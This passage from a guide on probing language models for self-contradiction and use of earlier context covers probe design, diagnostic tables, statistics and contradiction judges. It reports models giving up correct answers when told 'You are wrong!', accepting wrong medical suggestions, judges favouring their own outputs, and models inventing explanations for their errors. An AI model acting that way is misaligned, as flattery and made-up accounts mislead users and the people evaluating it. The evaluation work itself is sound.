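The reverse also happens when an ordinary question sounds like a riddle. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), nine models used the inventive reasoning that riddles require on 82.7 per cent of real riddles, but also on 49.7 per cent of plain questions worded like riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered most of the plain questions literally, but each of the other eight models looked for a trick in more than a third of them.

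*BrainBench* (2026) contains cases much like that of the user who has sold her car. Walking is usually good advice if a destination is nearby, but not if the user wants to take her car to be washed. Models averaged 40 per cent on questions with a hidden physical constraint of this kind, although they could easily have stated that a car wash requires a car.

Even an explicit rule in the prompt may not override what a model has learned. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested small models on maths problems with a changed rule, such as a new order of arithmetic operations. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent, and in one example the model used the standard order. If a user sets an unusual convention early in a conversation, a small model may return to the usual one even though the user's message is still in its input.

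### Length, difficulty and social pressure

Testers' unusual prompts are often also long, hard or confrontational, and any of these could cause an error. To attribute an error to rarity, we need comparisons that keep the other conditions nearly the same. In GPT-4's letter-counting test, for example, a list of 29 letters is slightly shorter than a list of 30 and no harder to count, so neither length nor difficulty can explain the drop of 80 percentage points. The sorting test shows that rarity and difficulty can also combine, since o1-preview handled reverse order well until the lists became harder.

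The effect of a conversation's length depends on the task. *HalluHard* (2026) measured how often models made things up over several turns. The rate rose in later turns when the models had to cite sources, but fell when they wrote code. The paper attributes the rise to models repeating their own earlier mistakes, because the same false citations often reappeared. The fall in the coding task suggests that added text is not harmful in itself.

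Social pressure can cause errors without any unusual wording. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the testers replied "You are wrong!" to each model's answers, whether or not they were right:

| Model | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 77 |

When told "you are wrong", Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 correct answers and corrected 11 wrong ones. Users often write this, so rarity is a poor explanation for the reversals. The large differences between models suggest that the behavior depends on how developers trained them. A tester who asks an odd question and then disputes the answer can't tell which one caused a change, so she should vary one at a time.

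### Whether odd prompts matter for normal use

Someone who wants help with a letter is unlikely to ask a chatbot to name a boat with an invented word. One could object that failures on such prompts reveal little about everyday use. People also behave differently when they are trying to make a model fail. Potts and Sudhof chose their conversations partly for this reason, since many other collections have users act as evaluators.

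The objection is right that a failure rate on probes is not a failure rate in use. How often users run into a failure depends on two things: how often a reply needs an earlier detail that the default answer doesn't supply, and how often the model then fails to use it. A probe measures only the model's failure rate in that situation, but the situation itself becomes more common as people give models longer tasks. Suppose a model fails in 2 per cent of such replies. A short chat with one of them carries a 2 per cent risk. A long work session with 30 carries a risk of

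$$1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 0.45$$

if the failures are independent.

Ordinary requests also leave a lot unsaid. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 2,000 real requests in the study by Potts and Sudhof, it was labelled as going ahead without asking for clarification it needed in 21.7 per cent of cases and as making an unstated assumption in 10.0 per cent. The figures for the older ChatGPT models were 39.5 and 15.8 per cent. Any such assumption may conflict with something the user adds later, which is how models got "lost in conversation" on tasks they could solve from a single message.

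Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, found similar problems with medical questions. They presented the possible answers over several messages instead of all at once. Across 17 models, this lowered accuracy and the ability to resist wrong suggestions by up to 30 per cent on average, and by as much as 65 per cent in some models. Models that had at first declined to choose an answer later switched to right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rates, which reached 50 per cent. Real patients suggest one possible diagnosis after another, though not as batches of multiple-choice options, so a model that accepts wrong suggestions as readily as right ones could mislead them in an ordinary conversation.

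## How to probe for contradiction and tell the causes apart

A behavioural probe is a prompt that tests whether a model keeps to what it said earlier, or whether it uses what the user told it. The simplest probe rephrases an earlier question. If a chatbot has said that it lives in Leeds, a tester might later ask which city it goes home to after work. Repeating the original wording would make the task easier, because the model could use attention to match the new question to the old one and copy its reply. The rephrased question still has to ask for the same fact, so "Where are you from?" wouldn't work, because someone who lives in Leeds may come from Hull.

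A harder probe is to ask a question whose answer depends on the earlier statement. For example, after the model writes that a museum is closed on Mondays, the tester can say that she is free only on Monday and ask what she could see that day. If the model recommends the museum, it has contradicted itself, even if it could still repeat the closing day when asked.

Another probe is to ask about an unusual detail, for which the model has no default answer. For example, a user mentions that her ferret is called Thursday and later asks the model to write a label for its cage.

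To test whether a model will ask for something it has already been told, the tester states a fact and later makes a request that depends on it. For example, she says that she is flying from Lisbon, talks about something else, and then writes, "Help me find a flight to Oslo. Ask me anything you need to know first." She should also run the same conversation without mentioning Lisbon. If the model still doesn't ask for the departure city, then its not asking in the first version doesn't show that it remembered Lisbon. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark for clarifying questions, lists repeated clarification among the common failures.

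All these probes work better in a forked conversation, where the tester copies the transcript and continues each copy with a different question, so that no probe influences the answer to another. The Hangman experiments used forks to show that a model would accept two different secret words. In their guessing game, Luo and colleagues numbered the candidates from 0 to 9 so that each answer was a single token. A tester with access to token probabilities can then read the probability of each answer from one run. This single-run method doesn't work for models that write reasoning first, because the answer depends on what they write.

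### Diagnosing the dog case

Suppose a user says early in a conversation that she has a dog. After twenty messages about films and cooking, she writes, "What else would you like to know about me?" and the model asks whether she has any pets. A tester saves the transcript up to her last message and runs every test on a copy.

She begins with the input the model received, which may differ from the conversation on the screen. She can check the application's log to see whether the sentence about the dog was there or a summary had replaced it. If the provider returns encrypted summaries, she can't check this and has to rely on the model's answers. She also can't tell from a log whether the software deleted cache entries, so she should repeat the test with a full cache if she can.

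If the sentence is in the input, she asks directly, "Which animal did I say I have?" The answer "a dog" could be a guess, so she also tries a copy of the input in which the animal is a ferret. She then tests the inference with a question such as "Would a flat with a no-pets rule suit me?", which the model can answer only by connecting the dog with pets.

Three changes to the transcript help narrow down the cause. In one copy, the tester adds a reminder to consider what the user has already said about herself, without mentioning animals. In another, the tester moves the sentence about the dog into the user's last message. In a third, the tester leaves that sentence in place and removes the messages about films and cooking.

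Removing text from a conversation can reveal two different problems, because the model's own replies disappear along with the user's messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by rerunning real conversations with only the user's messages and a short placeholder for each reply. It also tested keeping only the last exchange, shortening each reply to one sentence, and deleting the whole history. In one conversation, a user received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting that caused a bug when the old reply was in its input, but wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

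Huang and colleagues also found that 36.4 per cent of users' follow-up messages could be answered without any conversation history. A good reply to an arbitrary follow-up is therefore weak evidence that the model used the conversation. The tester needs a message whose answer depends on earlier turns.

Here is how the dog case might turn out, with made-up results from 20 runs of each copy:

| Copy of the transcript | Result |
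|---|---|
| Unchanged | Asks about pets in 12 runs |
| Sentence about the dog deleted | Asks about pets in 5 |
| Direct question about the animal | Right in 20 |
| Question about the no-pets rule | Right in 19 |
| Reminder added | Asks about pets in 2 |
| Sentence moved into the last message | Asks about pets in 9 |
| Messages in between removed | Asks about pets in 10 |

The model can find the sentence and connect dogs with pets. It asks about pets more often when the user has mentioned a dog than when she hasn't, so the sentence affects the reply, but in the wrong direction. With the reminder, the model almost stops asking. The most likely explanation is a missing inference, meaning the model doesn't apply the fact when it chooses what to ask. "Do you have any other pets?" would not count as a failure in any of these runs.

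#### What each pattern suggests

Other patterns point to other causes. The last three rows of this table concern the model's own answers, which need their own probes.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The sentence is missing from the input, and restoring it fixes the reply | Loss of context |
| The sentence is in the log, but the model finds it only with a full cache | Deleted cache entries |
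| The direct question fails, but works when the sentence is closer or the conversation shorter | Fading influence of earlier text |
| The direct question works, but the no-pets question fails | Missing inference: the model doesn't connect the dog with pets |
| Both questions work, and a reminder stops the redundant question | Missing inference: the model doesn't apply the fact without prompting |
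| Both questions work, but a reminder doesn't help | A strong habit of asking the stock question |
| Copies of one transcript give different answers about something the model claims to have chosen | The model never settled on an answer |
| The answer becomes right when the tester removes the model's earlier reply | The model clings to an early guess |
| The answer is right until the user objects without giving a reason | The model gives up a correct answer |

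These patterns suggest a cause but do not prove it. A reminder can help a model find a sentence as well as apply it. Moving the sentence into the user's last message changes both its distance and its position, and any fact is prominent there. Removing messages both shortens the input and removes distractions. The tester can separate these effects by replacing the messages with unrelated text of the same length. More than one fault may be present.

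#### Chance or a stable failure

A single reply says little, because sampling is random. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) found that a model is often one token away from a very different answer. If the model asks about pets in a share $p_1$ of runs with one copy and $p_2$ with another, and each copy has $n$ runs, the difference between the two shares has a 95 per cent margin of error of roughly

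$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

In the made-up results, the reminder lowered the share from 60 to 10 per cent, a drop of 50 points, give or take 25, so it almost certainly helped. Moving the sentence lowered the share by 15 points, give or take 31, which could easily be chance. With only five runs per copy, the margin would be about 50 points, so even the reminder's effect would be uncertain. If a failure never occurs in 20 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

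More runs of one transcript only show how the model behaves on that transcript. The failure may depend on how the user phrased the sentence about her dog, so the tester should also vary the wording, the animal and the topics in between.

### Scoring contradictions

Large tests need software to decide whether each pair of replies is a contradiction. In 2020, Nie and colleagues built a dataset called DECODE to train classifiers for the task. They gave people existing dialogues and asked them to add one or two lines, so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said. This produced 17,713 contradictory dialogues, and the researchers added an equal number without contradictions.

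They then compared two kinds of classifier. One read the whole dialogue at once. The other compared the last line, $u_n$, with each of the speaker's earlier lines and kept the highest score:

$$\max_{u_i \in S} f(u_i, u_n)$$

Here $S$ is the set of earlier lines by that speaker, and $f$ is the estimated probability that two lines contradict each other. The table shows how often each classifier was right.

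| Test | Whole dialogue | Pair by pair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions written by people | 96.9% | 93.2% |
| Chats between people and bots | 70.0% | 84.7% |
| Dialogues with the contradicted lines removed | 34.4% | 78.4% |

In the last test, the whole-dialogue classifier still reported a contradiction about two times out of three, even though none remained. It had probably learned how people write when they contradict themselves on purpose, which would also explain why it did so much worse on real bots, whose contradictions are accidental. Comparing pairs of statements worked better on bots, but it leaves out what the other speaker said, and an answer like "no, never" can't be judged without the question.

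#### When contradictions are rare

Half the dialogues in those tests on written and human–bot conversations ended in a contradiction. In the complete human–bot chats, only about 4 per cent of the lines were contradictions, even though the researchers had told some of the people to provoke them. The pair-by-pair classifier caught 74 per cent of the contradictions, but only 24 per cent of the lines it flagged really were contradictions. The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is

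$$\frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of lines that are contradictions, $r$ is the share of contradictions that the classifier catches, and $f$ is now the share of harmless lines that it flags by mistake. The published figures imply that $f$ was about 10 per cent. With equal numbers of contradictions and harmless lines, nearly 9 flags in 10 would have been correct. In the real chats, false alarms outnumbered real finds by about three to one. Such a classifier can pick out lines for a person to check, but a raw count of its flags would greatly exaggerate how often a bot contradicts itself.

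A classifier can also help to prevent contradictions. Nie and colleagues had the 2.7-billion-parameter bot from 2020 produce several candidate replies and used the classifier to rank the contradictory ones lower. With random sampling, the share of replies that people judged contradictory fell from 31.8 to 25.6 per cent. With beam search it fell from 38.3 to 32.0 per cent, though the candidates were often so alike that there was little to choose from. Both starting rates are high because half the conversations came from points where a bot had contradicted itself.

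Re-ranking with random sampling had cut contradictions to 1.1 per cent as measured by the classifier, but that figure was bound to be low because the same classifier had chosen the replies. A tester who uses a classifier to improve a model needs a different judge to measure the improvement.

#### Language models as judges

Current language models are much better at this. Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025), in *VISTA*, asked several models to find contradictions in 500 dialogues, half of which contained one. Their scores use F1, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of contradictions found:

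$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

GPT-5 scored 89.1 out of 100 when simply asked to judge the dialogue. VISTA, the system the paper introduces, splits each reply into single claims and checks them against a list of earlier claims. With GPT-5 doing the checking, VISTA scored 24.9 because it found only 15 per cent of the contradictions. Its score rose to 86.1 when the researchers added the full dialogue to each check.

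One of their examples shows why the dialogue mattered. The claims "the assistant's brother lives out of town" and "the assistant's brother lives in the city" could both be true of someone with two brothers, but in the conversation both clearly referred to the same brother.

An F1 score can also make a poor judge look better than it is. Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.0 as a simple judge, but a program that called every dialogue contradictory would have scored 66.7. The model came close to doing that, flagging 94 per cent of the contradictory dialogues and nearly as many of the consistent ones.

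GPT-5's result also depends on the balanced test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the dialogues without contradictions. At the same error rate, if only 4 per cent of cases were contradictions, about a third of its flags would be correct, so a person would still have to check them.

#### Answers that clash only as a set

Comparing two statements at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a model says that Ana arrived before Ben, that Ben arrived before Carla, and that Carla arrived before Ana. Any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three.

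Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, test for such clashes with 390 sets of premises about matters such as scheduling and access rights. The model says whether each of several statements follows from the premises, conflicts with them, or can't be decided. Software translates the answers into logic and adds them to the premises:

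$$B_t = \phi(P) \land \psi_1 \land \dots \land \psi_t$$

Here $\phi(P)$ stands for the premises and $\psi_i$ for what the model committed to in answer $i$. A program called a solver then checks whether everything in $B_t$ can be true at once.

DeepSeek-R1 got 80 per cent of the individual answers right, but only 56 per cent of its sets of answers were consistent. After the model revised the answers that the solver flagged as conflicting, 94 per cent of the sets were consistent and 85 per cent of the answers were right. Because the solver both guided the revisions and scored their consistency, the rise in accuracy is more independent evidence that the method helps.

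The 56 per cent figure does not measure how often the model contradicts itself in conversation, because in that run it answered each question separately, without seeing its other answers. The premises are also part of $B_t$, so one answer that conflicts with them makes the whole set inconsistent. A model could score perfectly by always answering "can't be decided", since that commits it to nothing, but Salla and colleagues checked for this and found that the share of such answers hardly changed.

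#### Shifted qualifiers and implied conflicts

Small changes of wording, such as the shifted qualifiers in *RankJudge*, are harder to judge. In that test, a judge sees a flawed conversation next to a sound one about the same document and must name the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault. All 21 judges got the same result on only 2 of 96 pairs with a self-contradiction, compared with 52 of 156 pairs where the assistant made up an answer. Weak judges often noticed a self-contradiction but labelled it as evasion.

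Judges also favoured conversations they generated themselves. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh and Opus rose from eleventh to third. Testers should therefore avoid using the same model to write the test and judge the results. They should also count weakened claims separately from outright contradictions.

Conflicts that nobody states openly are harder still to detect. In *Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human–LLM Dialogue*, Wang, Zhu and Ning (2026) studied users whose later requests clash with their earlier ones. In one case, a user plans a trip with his wife and children, then asks for a wine-pairing dinner and a late-night jazz show. The researchers asked 16 models to classify such messages. On average, the models recognised 25 per cent of the conflicts, and the best recognised 53 per cent.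 In most of the errors the researchers examined, the model had treated the message as a normal continuation.

These were conflicts in what users wanted, not contradictions by a model, and some are debatable, since the parents might hire a babysitter. But a judge needs the same kind of inference to notice the contradiction when a stay-at-home mom says she has no children. Specific questions help, as they did with the nut allergy. A judge can answer "Does the reply assume that the speaker has no children?" more easily than "Is this consistent?"

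#### Justified changes

A judge must also recognise when a change is legitimate. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes a user who first gives her coffee brand the slogan "Fueling your day" and later changes it to "Relax and unwind". An assistant that uses the new slogan is following instructions, but a simple comparison would find a contradiction. Its software stores the claims in a conversation as a network and looks for negations, opposites and changed numbers. When a user revises something, the software leaves the old claim out of the comparison for that turn.

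The software also distinguishes properties that can have several values, such as a person's pets, from those that can have only one, such as a product's launch date. A change is also legitimate when the model openly corrects itself.

### When the probe causes the failure

A probe becomes part of the input, so it can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* by running each of 414 tasks in four versions. In one task, a user is buying four bags. In the first version, the conversation simply continues. In the second, the user asks two neutral questions about the order. In the third, the user suggests buying two bags and then rejects the idea, and in the fourth, the user suggests two bags and accepts the idea.

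| Path | Average accuracy of eight models |
|---|---|
| No interruption | 55.4% |
| Neutral questions | 51.0% |
| Change suggested and accepted | 49.9% |
| Change suggested and rejected | 47.4% |

Neither the neutral questions nor the rejected suggestion changed the task, yet both lowered accuracy. Even when the whole task and the rejection were in one message, accuracy was 84.2 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent for the plain task. Chen and colleagues explain that models treat what someone has mentioned as if it still applied. A tester who asks ten questions in one conversation may therefore cause some of the later errors. Asking each question in a separate fork of the conversation keeps earlier probes from affecting later ones, and a fork with a harmless question of similar length shows how much the interruption alone matters.

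A leading question can cause the contradiction. If a bot has said that it lives in Leeds, "You live in London, don't you?" gives it a false answer to agree with. A bot that says yes has contradicted itself, but it may have found the earlier statement and agreed anyway. "What's your dog called?" has the same problem if the bot has said that it has no pets. Such questions are a fair test of whether a model gives in to users. To test whether it uses its earlier statement, the tester should ask an open question, such as "Where do you live?", in a separate copy of the conversation. If the model answers "Leeds" to the open question and "yes" to the leading one, it contradicted itself by agreeing with the user, not by forgetting.

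A model's own account of why it contradicted itself is not reliable evidence of the cause. If a user mentions their dog and the model later asks whether they have any pets, it may apologise when challenged and say that it lost track of the earlier message. It generates this explanation like any other reply, by continuing the transcript, and "I lost track" is a common thing to say after such a complaint. The transcript contains the complaint, but no record of the attention weights or of which inference the model failed to draw.

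A tester can check whether these explanations are evidence of the cause by producing failures whose cause she knows. She deletes the sentence about the dog before the model replies in one set of conversations and leaves it in place in another. She keeps only the conversations in which the reply contains a question about pets, restores any deleted sentences, complains, and requests an explanation. If "I lost track" appears equally often in both sets, that explanation is no evidence for either cause. Reasoning that the model wrote before the faulty reply is more useful because it was part of the input for that reply. If that reasoning mentions the dog, the model had retrieved the sentence.
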